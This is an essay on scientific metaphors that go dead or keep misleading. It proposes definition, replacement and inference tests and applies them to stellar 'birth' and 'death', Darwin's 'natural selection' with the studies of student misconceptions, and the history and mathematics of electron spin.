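# Scientific metaphors: when they go dead and when they keep misleading

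## How a borrowed word becomes a technical term

Scientists who need a name for something new often borrow an everyday word. Physicists say that electrons have spin, though no part of an electron turns like a top. Biologists call genes selfish, though genes have no wishes. Security researchers call some self-copying programs viruses, though these programs infect nothing alive. AI researchers now write that a system "wants" to finish its task, but it is much less clear which parts of the everyday meaning they intend to leave out. Each of these words brought associations from ordinary life. How can we tell when a word has lost them?

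Asking specialists whether they still notice the comparison is only a start. People can keep drawing conclusions from a comparison they no longer notice, and they can notice one without being misled by it.

### What a borrowed word brings along

A metaphor applies a word to something outside the word's literal range and leaves the hearer to work out the likeness. According to the science educator Keith Taber in *Of undead trees, silent genes and chaperone proteins*, the term "electric charge" began this way, from the "charge" loaded into a firearm for the next shot. The firearm load is the word's *ordinary sense*, which is what it meant before a science borrowed it. The property that makes two electrons repel each other is its *technical sense*, which is what specialists now use it to mean.

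In *More about metaphor*, the philosopher Max Black (1977) describes the implications a word carries when it is used as a metaphor, as in "Marriage is a zero-sum game". A zero-sum game is a contest in which one of two opponents can win only at the other's expense, so the hearer begins to think of marriage as a struggle and of one spouse's satisfaction as the other's loss, though nobody has said so outright. Black calls such a set of implications an "implicative complex". A *connotation* is a single implication in the set, a conclusion that people tend to draw from the word's ordinary sense when they hear it. Black also imagines a scientist's child who hears about a "field of force" and asks who ploughs it, drawing a connotation that physicists never meant to import.

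Other connotations are the reason for borrowing the word. *Historical Dismissal and Neglect of Metaphor by Science and Philosophy*, a chapter from a book on metaphor in the life sciences, recounts how the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted them in 1966. When gas molecules are described as little billiard balls, some properties of the balls carry over to the molecules, such as moving and colliding (Hesse's positive analogies). Others do not, such as being red or white (negative analogies). The rest are neutral, meaning physicists do not yet know whether they carry over but can find out. Hesse valued metaphors largely for this third group. But sorting the properties requires knowledge of gases, so a person who has only heard the phrase "billiard balls" cannot do it.

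### What it means for a metaphor to die

A *dead metaphor* is a borrowed word that its users understand without thinking of its ordinary sense. For example, we say that rivers, taps and fences run. Nobody would now object that rivers have no legs, though *Metaphor and Meaning* points out that someone might have when the expression was new.

Philosophers and linguists disagree about what has happened to such a word. For Black, a dead metaphor "is not a metaphor at all", and listing it as a kind of metaphor is like treating a corpse as a special kind of person. He proposed replacing dead and alive with extinct, dormant and active. "Muscle" is extinct because it comes from the Latin for "little mouse", a comparison no one will revive. "Obligation" is dormant because it contains an idea of bondage that a writer could still usefully bring back. Active metaphors are those that people perceive as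 metaphors. Black did not expect much from this scheme either, and turned his attention to active metaphors.

The linguist George Lakoff (1987), in *The death of dead metaphor*, rejected the category of dead metaphor. He argued that it is left over from a folk theory that places metaphor in language, especially poetic language, rather than in thought. On that theory, a metaphor dies when the phrase becomes ordinary. Lakoff replied that the so-called dead metaphors are a mixed group, and that some are the "most alive" of all because people constantly use them to think. One example from his wider work is the habit of talking about arguments as wars, a comparison he believed people still think with even though few notice it.

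This breaks up the sharp line between living and dead, and the philosopher Josef Stern (2007), in *The Life and Death of a Metaphor, or the Metaphysics of Metaphor*, supplies a way to speak of degrees. He separates two uses of "dead". In one, a dead metaphor is to a metaphor as fake fur is to fur, which is Black's position. In the other, an expression is still a metaphor but has lost some of its vitality, and Stern measures the loss by how little the interpretation depends on the particular occasion. Call any politician a gorilla and the meaning is much the same each time. "Juliet is the sun" and "Achilles is the sun" mean very different things, so that metaphor is in good health after four centuries of quotation. Frequent use, then, does not kill a metaphor by itself. (How metaphors change with repetition is also a matter for experiment, and psychologists have run some.)

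In *The Death of Metaphor*, Andrzej Pawelec (2006) defends the everyday notion of a dead metaphor against Lakoff. On this view, a metaphor is dead when nobody needs the older meaning to understand the word. Metaphors die gradually, and a pun can briefly revive them. Pawelec objects that the mental mappings that Lakoff says keep a metaphor alive are unconscious by definition and tied to nothing observable in the brain, so Lakoff's account replaces a distinction ordinary speakers could apply with a theoretical one they cannot.

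Pawelec is right that a criterion nobody can apply is of little use. But Lakoff's worry still holds, at least for science, because a hidden comparison can be detected from the conclusions people draw. Suppose an astronomer says that a star has died and honestly reports no thought of animals or funerals. By Black's standard, the metaphor is gone. If the same astronomer then reasons about the star in ways that make sense only for organisms, the comparison still partly shapes that reasoning. The definition above covers only what people notice, so it needs a second term beside it. A *misleading metaphor* is a borrowed word, dead or not, that leads people to false conclusions through its ordinary sense.

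The two properties combine freely:

| | Causes no errors | Causes errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Felt as a metaphor** | "I'm drowning in paperwork." Nobody sends for a lifeguard. | "Your immune system is an army." People conclude that a stronger one is always better, though an overactive one causes allergies. |
| **Not felt as a metaphor** | "The tap is running." | Pencil "lead". A parent whose child chews a pencil fears lead poisoning, though the core is graphite and clay. |

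Pencil lead is graphite, but a parent whose child has chewed a pencil may worry about lead poisoning because they don't know the name isn't literal. The metaphor of the immune system as an army is easier to correct, because a patient who is told "it's only a metaphor" knows what to discount.

### Three tests

The three tests below are meant to show which cell a scientific term belongs in. We developed them for this reference, drawing on the literature on metaphor, verbal disputes and naming in computer science.

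**The definition test** is whether an agreed definition settles disputed cases without appeal to the word's ordinary sense. The idea comes from work on arguments about words, such as David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes*, which starts from William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing from north to east to south to west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once the parties choose a meaning, they have nothing left to argue about. A technical term passes the test when specialists can settle their hard cases the same way, by their own definition, without asking what the word would mean when applied to a top or an animal.

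A word's connotations can still influence people after someone defines it. Chalmers observes that words such as "torture" and "terrorism" keep their force in politics even after a philosopher has carefully distinguished their senses.

**The replacement test** is to replace a word with a meaningless label and check whether every argument that used the word still holds. It descends from advice the computer scientist Drew McDermott gave in 1976, which Melanie Mitchell quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). McDermott warned that a programmer who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needed to be shown. He suggested renaming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding. In *Truly Part of You*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and reasoning, extends the test to every suggestive name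 in a program's store of "facts". If random symbols replace them all, a reader may be unable to tell whether the program is about happiness or hamburgers, because the English names supplied all of its apparent content.

**The inference test** is whether people who use the word draw false conclusions that only the ordinary sense supports. It requires evidence about people, whereas the other two tests require a definition and an argument to examine. Errors with other causes don't count. For example, if a student gets a star's age wrong through a slip in arithmetic, the word "age" did not cause the error.

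### The tests at work: how stars are born and die

Astronomers have talked about the lives of stars for about a century. In *The passing of stars*, Taber cites a 1927 research paper in which Gustav Strömberg wrote of "the whole lifetime of a star" without explaining the phrase. In 1965 Kip Thorne published an article in *Science* on gravitational collapse and "the death of a star", also without explanation. Three astronomers on a BBC radio programme spoke of old stars, dead stars and stars that do not live alone. Taber concludes that astronomers talk this way to one another, and that the three were not simplifying for the audience.

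The words "birth" and "death" have fairly exact technical senses when applied to stars. Gravity pulls a cloud of material together, and the material heats up as it grows denser. The star is born when the material is hot and dense enough for nuclear fusion to sustain itself. Pressure from the fusion then holds the star up against its own gravity. The star dies when too little fuel remains to maintain that pressure, and it collapses.

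Supernova 1987A is a hard case for the definition test. *The supernova and the quasar* describes the original star as about twenty times as massive as the Sun. The explosion left a core and a great deal of ejected material. In the ordinary sense of "die", one could argue about whether the star died or changed into something else, since an animal that dies does not carry on in another form. The technical sense passes the test because it settles the question. The star died because fusion stopped supporting it. By the same definition, a burnt-out core that still glows is dead, and a star that has moved on from hydrogen to fusing heavier elements is alive as long as the fusion holds it up.

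For the replacement test, "E1" stands for the start of self-sustaining fusion and "E2" for the final collapse. Thorne argues, roughly, that only a few stars in our galaxy die per century because stars take so long to use up their nuclear fuel, many billions of years in most cases. The argument works just as well with "reach E2" in place of "die". On the radio programme, Carolin Crawford explained that massive stars have shorter lifetimes, which she called counter-intuitive, because they use up their fuel so much faster. Her explanation is about fuel and rates, so "the interval from E1 to E2" can replace "lifetime". The replacement does not work in an argument that no astronomer makes: stars die, so they must once have been alive, so they must feed. If stars "reach E2", it does not follow that they were once alive. The conclusion is also false, since a star takes in very little new material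 once it has formed.

The inference test is less conclusive here. None of Taber's examples shows an astronomer reaching a false conclusion because of these words, although he was not looking for one. A member of the public might suppose that a dead star has vanished or gone dark, or that later "generations" of stars are the offspring of earlier ones, as children are of their parents. These misreadings are hypothetical. Taber says he would like to know what someone who had never met the metaphor would make of it, and suggests the question as a student research project.

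### Why each test needs running twice

Astronomers and their audience may therefore understand the same word differently. Taber calls words of this sort "phantom metaphors", which are dead for experts but come back to life when an outsider reads them. He compares the process to seawater freezing, when the ice shuts out the salt. As a metaphor hardens into a technical term, specialists keep the part of the comparison they wanted and drop the rest. A newcomer learns the word without its history and cannot tell the specialists' meaning from what Taber calls "semantic residue".

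Taber collected examples from a textbook chapter on red blood cells. *Chaperone proteins* help to assemble haemoglobin. *Silent genes* are inactive in a given tissue. The *vascular tree* is the branching system of blood vessels, which has branches and twigs but no leaves or fruit. Haematologists read these terms as plain names, but to anyone else they look like figures of speech, and the reader has to decide how far the likeness goes. Taber admits that this chapter probably confuses few people, because its readers are graduates and professionals. The confusion starts when the same words reach a school class or a newspaper, and specialists are badly placed to foresee it because they stopped noticing the metaphors long ago.

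*Historical Dismissal and Neglect of Metaphor by Science and Philosophy* contrasts two ways in which outsiders can misread biologists' terms. Biologists use "cells" literally, though an outsider may suspect a metaphor. With "selfish genes", biologists say that they are speaking figuratively, but outsiders may take the phrase literally. Whether a use is literal depends on the community and the date, so a judgment about a word needs to specify whose use it describes.

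The results of the first two tests also vary from person to person. Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "light is waves". Physicists mean something mathematical by "wave" and could use any other label for it. Someone who has only been told the sentence knows the word and perhaps pictures ripples, so replacing the word with a meaningless label would leave that person with nothing. The same is true of a child who knows only that stars die. A definition can fix this. Crawford in effect gave one on the radio programme when she said that a star exists as a star for as long as it has enough fuel to stall the collapse. Thorne, writing for scientists, saw no need for one.

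Specialists need to run the tests for themselves too. Mitchell considers the defence that an *anthropomorphic term*, a word for human traits or mental states applied to something that is not human, is harmless shorthand among AI researchers, who know what they mean by it. She answers that such shorthand can mislead the public and can also shape how the experts think about their own systems without their noticing. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it can be checked with the inference test. Specialists are also newcomers outside their own narrow field, so a haematologist reading an astronomy journal understands the deaths of stars much as everyone else does.

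## Natural selection: Darwin's prediction that the metaphor would fade

Charles Darwin expected non-specialists to understand "natural selection" as specialists did once they got used to the term. *On the Origin of Species* (1859) argued that more organisms are born than can survive, that they differ from one another, and that those with even a slight advantage have the best chance of surviving and breeding. Over many generations, their traits become more common. Darwin named this process after the way farmers and pigeon fanciers select the animals they breed from. Some early readers concluded that his theory needed somebody to do the selecting, even though a drought, unlike a farmer, has no preferences.

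The comparison with breeding helped Darwin work out his theory. According to Blancke, Schellens and colleagues in *From ends to causes (and back again) by metaphor*, Darwin's first image, in his notebook for September 1838, was of a hundred thousand wedges forcing adapted forms into the gaps in nature and thrusting weaker ones out. At that stage he thought breeding a poor comparison, because breeders follow their own fancy while nature fits organisms to their conditions. By March 1839 he had accepted the comparison, which gave him plenty of data from breeders and made a mindless process easier to think about. Blancke and colleagues call it a paradox that a metaphor so useful to its inventor misled so many readers.

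### The reply of 1861

Many reviewers thought Darwin was implying that a deity did the selecting, according to Gordon Chancellor's introduction, *Darwin's Origin of species, third edition (1861)*. Darwin answered them in a passage he added to the third edition, which can be seen in Darwin Online's comparison of all six editions. He wrote that some readers had imagined that selection produces variations, when it only preserves useful ones that have already occurred. Others thought the animals must be choosing, and objected that the term could not apply to plants, which have no will. Others complained that he wrote of selection as an active power or deity.

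Darwin conceded that "natural selection" was, taken literally, a "misnomer". But he pointed out that chemists spoke of the "elective affinities" of the elements, meaning their tendency to combine with some substances rather than others, and nobody accused them of believing that an acid chooses its base. Nor did anyone object when an author wrote that the attraction of gravity rules the planets. Darwin argued that everyone knew what such expressions meant and that they were almost necessary for brevity. He predicted that "with a little familiarity such superficial objections will be forgotten."

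Darwin predicted that the metaphor would go dead with use. He expected people to stop objecting to the word and to understand it, and he treated the second as nearly true already. But people can stop objecting without understanding, because a reader who believes in a literal selector has nothing to object to.

The chemists' metaphor was also less likely to mislead than Darwin acknowledged, because no rival theory held that acids make choices. But many of Darwin's readers had grown up with natural theology, which infers a creator from the intricacy of living things. Its best-known author, William Paley, argued that an eye needs a maker just as a watch does. Paley's readers already believed in a chooser, and the word "selection" seemed to confirm that belief.

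Historians disagree about how far Darwin himself thought of natural selection as an agent that chooses. Blancke and colleagues describe one reading in which he borrowed the language of natural theology to persuade an audience that already used it. The historian Robert Richards argues instead that Darwin modeled selection on a powerfully intelligent being with foresight. If Richards is right, the metaphor influenced Darwin's own thinking even though he knew it was a metaphor.

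### Wallace's replacement

Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, thought the term was misleading readers. In a letter to Darwin, which the Darwin Correspondence Project publishes as *From A. R. Wallace 2 July 1866*, he gave two recent examples. An article in the *Quarterly Journal of Science* had accused Darwin of something like blindness for not seeing that selection requires "the constant watching of an intelligent 'chooser'". The French philosopher Paul Janet had apparently made much the same complaint, though Wallace knew of it only from a review. Wallace had also often heard the objection in conversation, and he blamed it almost entirely on the term itself, on the constant comparison with breeding, and on Darwin's habit of personifying nature.

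Wallace proposed replacing "natural selection" with "survival of the fittest", which the philosopher Herbert Spencer had coined in 1864. Wallace thought Spencer's phrase stated the facts plainly, while "natural selection" was a metaphor for them. He predicted that Spencer's phrase "could not possibly be denied or misunderstood". According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, Wallace went through his copy of the *Origin*, crossed out every "natural selection" and pencilled in "survival of the fittest".

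Darwin replied within three days, in *To A. R. Wallace 5 July*. He thought "survival of the fittest" was an excellent phrase but awkward as the subject of a verb. Selection can preserve a variation, but it is hard to write that survival of the fittest preserves one. Darwin still saw some advantage in the link with breeding, and thought that "natural selection" was already too widely used to give up. The letter repeats the 1861 prediction that objections would "grow weaker and weaker" as the term became intelligible. But Darwin doubted whether any term would have made the subject clear to some minds, since people still absurdly misunderstood Thomas Malthus on population.

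Darwin kept the term "natural selection", but in the fifth edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1869) he added "survival of the fittest" to the title of the chapter on natural selection and to thirteen other places in the book.

Wallace's prediction fared badly. People took "survival of the fittest" to mean that the strongest or healthiest survive, because that is how they ordinarily use "fit". Biologists now use *fitness* for reproductive success, so a frail animal that raises ten young is fitter than a strong one that raises two. Gregory (2009), in *Understanding Natural Selection*, a review of the concept and of research on how people misunderstand it, lists further faults. The phrase puts too much weight on survival, although a trait that shortens life can spread if its carriers leave more offspring. It draws attention to whole organisms, although traits and genes can also be more or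 less fit. It also sounds circular, because it seems to define the fittest as those that survive. Gregory answers that biologists can predict which traits will succeed in an environment and then measure whether they do.

Wallace's phrase removed the suggestion that someone does the selecting, but it introduced a suggestion of athletic ability. Two of the studies in Gregory's review, one of 42 first-year students in Minnesota and one of 141 undergraduates in Ohio, found students who connected "fitness" with physical condition. The inference test is meant to catch this kind of error, because little besides the everyday meaning of the word links leaving many offspring with being in good shape.

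### What biologists mean by selection

The term "natural selection" passes the definition test because specialists no longer need to refer to a breeder to define it. Gregory defines it as a non-random difference in reproduction that leads to an increase in beneficial heritable traits. Some of Darwin's critics were puzzled about whether selection applies to plants, but biologists can answer that by looking at seeds and seedlings, without deciding whether a plant has a will.

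The term is still somewhat ambiguous. In his letter, Wallace also pointed out that Darwin used "natural selection" sometimes for the preservation of favourable variations and sometimes for the change that results. Darwin called the criticism unanswerable and doubted that anyone else had noticed. The textbook definitions that Gregory collected still divide in this way. One describes a process by which better-adapted forms become more common, and another describes only an average difference in survival or fertility. The two may give different answers about whether natural selection is occurring in a population that loses its largest and smallest members in every generation and stays the same on average. But biologists can avoid the confusion by saying which definition they are using.

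The replacement test is easiest to run on an equation. Take organisms that reproduce by copying themselves, as bacteria do, and let *p* be the proportion that carry a gene variant A. If carriers leave *a* offspring on average and the rest leave *b*, the proportion in the next generation is

*p*′ = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If 10% of a population carries variant A, and carriers leave 1.1 offspring for every 1 that the others leave, 10.9% of the next generation will be carriers. If nothing else changes, carriers will be in the majority after 24 generations and make up about 93% after 50. These numbers would be the same if the process were called "N1" instead of "selection".

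Breeders have an equation too, and it shows what survives of Darwin's comparison:

*R* = *h*²*S*

Here *S* is the difference between the average of the plants or animals that breed and the average of the whole population, *h*² is the share of the variation that parents pass on, and *R* is the change in the next generation's average. If a field of plants averages 100 cm, the parents average 110 cm and *h*² is 0.4, their offspring should average 104 cm under the same growing conditions. The equation has no term for who or what did the selecting, so the result is the same whether a gardener chose the parents by pulling up the short plants or taller neighbours shaded the short plants out.

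Wallace was annoyed by the argument that selection needs a chooser, so natural selection needs an intelligent one. The argument depends on the word "selection", because if "natural selection" is replaced with "N1", there is no reason to think that N1 needs a chooser.

### What students say

Darwin's forecast about objections has largely come true. Gregory's review, which spends a section on the faults of "survival of the fittest", uses "natural selection" throughout without apology. The forecast about understanding has not. These are some of the studies in the review:

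| Who took part | Explained or understood natural selection | Common mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Greek pupils aged 14–15 | 2% | Purposeful change to meet a need (53%), use and disuse of organs (16%) |
| 150 first-year medical students in Australia | 10% | Individual organisms adapt |
| 182 first-year biology majors in the north-eastern US | 3%, before the course | Goal-directed change, use and disuse |
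| 380 visitors to six US museums | 30% | Change in response to need |
| 157 second-year biology majors in Spain | 31–59% | Directed mutations, change in response to need |

The researchers asked different questions and marked the answers differently, so the rows can't be ranked, but most of the scores are very low. A few years' familiarity doesn't seem to help much either. When researchers in Sweden collected essays from the same 16 pupils at ages 13 and 16, the number who gave Darwinian explanations rose from one to two.

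Most of the mistakes are *teleological explanations*, which explain a thing by the purpose it serves. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* gives as an example the claim that giraffes got long necks because they needed them to reach high food. Some students also credit organisms with intentions. In interviews with 28 Israeli pupils, 81% of those in grade 10 believed that animals wish, try or strive, and 25% believed that plants do, whereas Darwin's critics had been sure that plants have no will.

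Darwin had also written that everyone knows what such expressions mean. In Israel in 1975, the science educator Ehud Jungwirth tested a similar claim by asking students to choose among set descriptions of adaptation. Only 9–12% of ninth-graders and 33–49% of university agriculture students avoided every description that included human traits. Further testing showed that most students took the descriptions with human traits literally.

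Some of the scoring may be too harsh. Kampourakis (2020), in *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education*, argues that purposes have a proper place in explanations by natural selection. We have hearts because hearts pump blood, in the sense that ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more offspring. For Kampourakis, the problem is the intuition that somebody or something designed the heart to pump blood. A pupil who writes "to pump blood" could mean either, and only a follow-up question would show which. But this argument doesn't excuse pupils who say that needing longer necks made giraffes grow them.

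### Is the word to blame?

The evidence that the word "selection" keeps leading people to see purpose in evolution is weaker than the percentages make it seem. The most common mistake in the table is to think that organisms change because they need to, and "selection" doesn't imply need. A breeder who wants bigger pigeons picks from the pigeons that already exist and cannot make them grow by needing bigger ones. A student who took Darwin's comparison seriously would therefore avoid this mistake. The ordinary sense of "selection" does support the idea that Nature chooses, but most of these studies measured something else.

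The mistakes are also older than the word "selection". Gregory notes that people had assumed for more than 2,000 years that parents pass on traits they acquire during life. Modern students also meet plenty of other misleading language. For example, a US National Institutes of Health website said that microbes faced with a drug "evolve new mechanisms" to resist it by changing their genetic structure. That explanation doesn't use the word "selection", but it is still wrong, because a few microbes happen to be resistant already, and they survive to multiply while the rest die.

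People also favour explanations based on purpose in subjects where Darwin's term plays no part, so the term is unlikely to be the cause there. Young children have told researchers that rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them. Casler and Kelemen (2008) asked Romanian Roma adults from one community to choose explanations for the properties of natural things. Those with little or no science schooling were more likely than their schooled neighbours to choose purpose-based explanations for non-living things.

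A scientific career doesn't remove the tendency either. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) asked physical scientists from top-ranked American universities to judge explanations of natural phenomena as true or false, some at speed and others with no time limit. The hurried scientists accepted more false teleological explanations but remained highly accurate on control items, so haste had not simply made them careless. Scientists accepted fewer of these explanations overall than undergraduates and other adults did. But a second study found no difference between scientists and humanities scholars, which suggests that long education helps and that training in science adds nothing further. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston conclude that people explain nature by purpose by default, and that education suppresses this habit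 without removing it. Because the participants were physical scientists, the result doesn't show that evolutionary biologists misread "selection" when they hurry.

The tendency to give teleological answers may not be as strong in every classroom. *Following Darwin's footsteps*, a study of an activity that taught natural selection to elementary school pupils, found unexpectedly few such answers.

All this makes Darwin's doubt of 1866 look more accurate than the prediction he made alongside it. If people tend to think in terms of purpose anyway, a better term might have helped them only a little. But a word can still strengthen an existing tendency, and we can test whether it does by changing the wording while keeping everything else the same.

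Blancke and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Cristine Legare and others that compared two kinds of explanation for children. Explanations based on what animals want harmed the children's understanding of biological change, but explanations based on what animals need did not. This suggests that some purposive wording does more harm than other kinds, but the result concerns "wants" and "needs", and Darwin's term contains neither word.

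*Do cavies talk* shows a stricter way to isolate the effect of wording. Its first study used picture books about unfamiliar animals with 70 children aged 3 to 5. All the books had realistic pictures, but some described the animals factually and others in human terms, so a difference in what the children later believed would point to the language. The books covered what animals are like, not how they evolve. To test Darwin's term in the same way, a researcher could give two classes the same lesson about drug-resistant bacteria, with "natural selection" in one version and "differences in reproduction" in the other, and then ask both classes whether anything chose which bacteria survived.

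## Electron spin: a picture replaced by mathematics

Darwin relied on familiarity to stop readers of "natural selection" from imagining a breeder. Mathematics replaced the picture behind "electron spin" more quickly. Within three years of proposing that the electron turns like a top, physicists had equations that explained more than that picture did, so they dropped it and kept the word. But students usually meet the word before the equations, and many still picture a rotating object.

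### The rotating electron

Atoms give off light at sharp wavelengths, called spectral lines, when their electrons drop to a lower energy level. By the early 1920s physicists could measure these lines much better than they could explain them. Many lines of the alkali metals, such as sodium, were close pairs. In a magnetic field some lines split again, in patterns that existing theory could not explain (the anomalous Zeeman effect).

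Physicists had labelled the state of an electron in an atom with three quantum numbers. In December 1924 Wolfgang Pauli proposed a further property with only two possible values. The physicist Domenico Giulini writes in *Electron Spin or "Classically Non-Describable Two-Valuedness"* (2007) that Pauli opposed every attempt to explain this property by the rotation of a material object.

Ralph Kronig made such an attempt early in 1925, suggesting that the electron turns on its axis. Pauli ridiculed the idea, and Kronig did not publish it. Young physicists later had a rhyme about this, which *The Stern-Gerlach Experiment and the Electron Spin* (2018) translates as "Kronig had almost invented spin/if Pauli had not frightened him."

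A few months later George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit, two students in Leiden, had the same idea without knowing about Kronig. In *Fifty Years of Spin*, Uhlenbeck recalls that Pauli's argument seemed like "abracadabra" because it was purely formal. Each quantum number was supposed to correspond to a degree of freedom, an independent way for the electron to move, so a fourth number needed a fourth way of moving. Uhlenbeck concluded that the electron must be rotating. Goudsmit, in his 1971 lecture *The discovery of the electron spin*, remembers replying, "What is a degree of freedom?" But he knew the spectra and could see how much a rotating electron would explain.

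A rotating charge acts as a small magnet. An electron moving round a nucleus is also in a magnetic field, because relative to the electron, the charged core of the atom is circling it. An electron that spins one way therefore has slightly more energy than one that spins the other way, so one energy level becomes two and one spectral line becomes a pair. The idea also gave the correct Zeeman patterns, provided that the electron was twice as magnetic as the simplest rotating charge with the same angular momentum. It also fitted a new scheme of energy levels for hydrogen that the two had just worked out, which allowed a line of ionized helium that Friedrich Paschen had seen but the accepted theory ruled out.

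The predicted gap between the paired levels was at first twice the observed one. In 1926, L. H. Thomas traced the discrepancy to a neglected effect of relativity. Pauli then accepted that the electron has its own angular momentum and magnetism, but not that it is a rotating ball. Giulini quotes a 1929 footnote in which Pauli calls the rotating structure inessential, and unattractive because it would have to move faster than light.

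### Faster than light

Uhlenbeck had already heard this objection in 1925 from Hendrik Lorentz, the grand old man of Dutch physics, who thought about the idea for a week and came back with a stack of calculations. A simpler version shows the problem. *Angular momentum* measures how much turning motion an object has. For a uniform sphere of mass *M* and radius *R*, with its equator moving at speed *v*, Newton's mechanics gives

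*L* = (2/5)*MRv*

The electron's angular momentum is *ħ*/2, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Setting *L* equal to *ħ*/2 and solving for the speed gives

*v* = 5*ħ* / (4*MR*)

The electron's mass is 9.11 × 10⁻³¹ kg. Its "classical radius" is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ m, roughly the size at which the energy of its electric field would account for all its mass. With these values, the equator would have to move at about 5.1 × 10¹⁰ metres per second, or 170 times the speed of light.

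Uhlenbeck remembered Lorentz's figure as about ten times the speed of light, and said the calculations were "above my head". Either figure was bad enough that Uhlenbeck wanted the paper back. Their professor, Paul Ehrenfest, had already sent it off, and told him, "You are both young enough to be able to afford a stupidity!" Niels Bohr was less worried, and said these were only classical difficulties that would disappear when someone found the real quantum theory.

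The figure of 170 times the speed of light depends on the radius chosen for the ball. The philosopher of physics Charles Sebens (2018), in *How Electrons Spin*, calls the classical radius an unreasonable choice, because if all the mass is in the surrounding field, the ball has none and its speed no longer matters. If the radius were 4.8 × 10⁻¹³ m, about 170 times the classical radius, the equator would move at the speed of light. But Giulini notes that experiments have probed the electron down to about 10⁻¹⁸ m without finding any parts, and the equator of a ball that small would have to move at nearly 500,000 times the speed of light.

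Newton's formula does not hold at such speeds, so these numbers only measure how badly the picture fits. Giulini also thinks the textbooks overstate the case against classical models. As far as Giulini knew, nobody had worked out an exact relativistic model of a rapidly rotating charged shell, including the stresses that hold it together, so nobody had proved that every classical model must fail.

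### What took the picture's place

In 1927 Pauli built spin into quantum mechanics without saying what, if anything, turns. In his theory a spin state is a pair of numbers, (*a*, *b*), which may involve *i*, the square root of −1. If a physicist measures the spin along a vertical axis, *z*, the chance of the result "up" is |*a*|² and the chance of "down" is |*b*|². "Up" means an angular momentum of +*ħ*/2 along the axis and "down" means −*ħ*/2. A measurement along any other axis also gives one of these two values.

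Three small grids of numbers, the *Pauli matrices*, represent measurements along three perpendicular axes:

| Axis | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| *y* | 0, −*i* | *i*, 0 |
| *z* | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |

The result of a measurement is certain only if the matrix for that axis leaves the pair unchanged or reverses the sign of both numbers. The *z* matrix turns (*a*, *b*) into (*a*, −*b*). It leaves (1, 0) unchanged, so that state is certain to give "up", and it turns (0, 1) into (0, −1), so that state is certain to give "down". The *x* matrix swaps the two numbers, so they are equal in its "up" state and have equal size but opposite signs in its "down" state. No pair gives a certain result for both axes, and an electron that is certain to be up along *z* has a 50% chance of being up along *x*. A top, by contrast, has a definite amount of turning about every axis at once.

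The two pictures also differ for a tilted spin. If a tiny top with angular momentum *ħ*/2 leans 60° from the vertical, every measurement of its angular momentum about the vertical gives *ħ*/2 × cos 60°, or *ħ*/4. An electron prepared as "up" along the same leaning axis gives only +*ħ*/2 or −*ħ*/2 when measured along the vertical, with a cos² 30°, or 75%, chance of +*ħ*/2. The average over many electrons is still *ħ*/4, so the top picture predicts the average correctly but not the individual results.

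Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach had seen the two values in 1922, before anyone knew what they were. They sent silver atoms through an uneven magnetic field, and the beam split in two. Little magnets pointing in random directions would have spread into a continuous smear.

A spin state also rotates differently from a ball. To turn it through an angle *θ* about the *z* axis, physicists multiply *a* by *e*^(−*iθ*/2) and *b* by *e*^(*iθ*/2). Because the angle is halved, a full turn of 360° multiplies both numbers by −1. The original pair returns only after a second full turn, making 720° in all, whereas a ball is back where it started after one. The minus sign makes no difference to an electron on its own, because squaring removes it. It matters when physicists split a beam, rotate the particles on one side and recombine the halves. A contributor to the Physics Forums thread *How do particles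 get their spin?* cites this kind of experiment as evidence of half-integer spin.

None of these rules contains a radius or a surface speed, so the theory has no faster-than-light equator to explain away.

### What physicists kept

Physicists still had a good reason to call the property spin. It is real angular momentum, and it can set an ordinary object turning.

The Einstein–de Haas effect shows that electron spin carries angular momentum. When a coil reverses the magnetization of an iron cylinder hanging from a thread, many of the cylinder's electrons flip from one direction to the other, which changes their angular momentum. The total angular momentum cannot change, so the cylinder starts turning to compensate. The effect is small. If two electrons in each atom flip, a cylinder 4 cm long and 2 mm across, weighing about a gram, turns at about a quarter of a degree per second. Even PBS's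 *Electrons Do Not Spin*, which rejects the spinning ball in its title, cites this effect and describes spin as an intrinsic angular momentum.

Some connotations of "spin" were right. The electron has angular momentum and magnetism, as a rotating charged object does, but physicists discarded the conclusion that only a solid body with a surface could have these properties.

### Is something turning after all?

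A few physicists and philosophers think rotation was dropped from textbooks too soon. Sebens credits the physicist Hans Ohanian with arguing in 1986 that the electron's angular momentum comes from energy circulating in its wave, and its magnetism from circulating charge. Sebens places the rotation in the Dirac field, which represents electrons in quantum field theory. The electron's mass and charge are spread through this field, so they can circulate slowly enough to obey relativity.

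In the simplest case, the electron is a bell-shaped packet of width *d*. At a distance *r* from the axis, its mass circulates at a speed of *ħr*/(2*Md*²) and its charge at *ħr*/(*Md*²). If *d* is ten times *ħ*/(*Mc*), where *c* is the speed of light, the mass at *r* = *d* moves at *c*/20 and the charge at *c*/10. On this account, the electron is twice as magnetic as expected because its charge circulates twice as fast as its mass. Sebens compares the electron to a fluid of heavy neutral particles and light charged ones, in which the two kinds can flow at different speeds.

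Some of the objections are technical. *Electron Wave Spin in a Quantum Well* (2022) points out that the total current in Ohanian's packet is zero, so the circulating part may cancel out and be impossible to observe. Sebens had also noticed this cancellation, and avoided it by removing the components of the packet that belong to positrons, the electron's antiparticles. That repair appeared to guarantee a minimum size for the electron, but Sebens withdrew this claim in *Possibility of Small Electron States* (2020). Sebens argues that the account survives because a very compressed electron is only weakly magnetic and has a lot of energy, so neither its charge nor its energy needs to move faster than light. Bialynicki-Birula and Bialynicka-Birula (2021), in *Comment on "Possibility of small electron states"*, reply that the whole approach misreads the Dirac function. Many photons can share one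 state and so build up a classical field, but electrons cannot, so there is no classical field to rotate.

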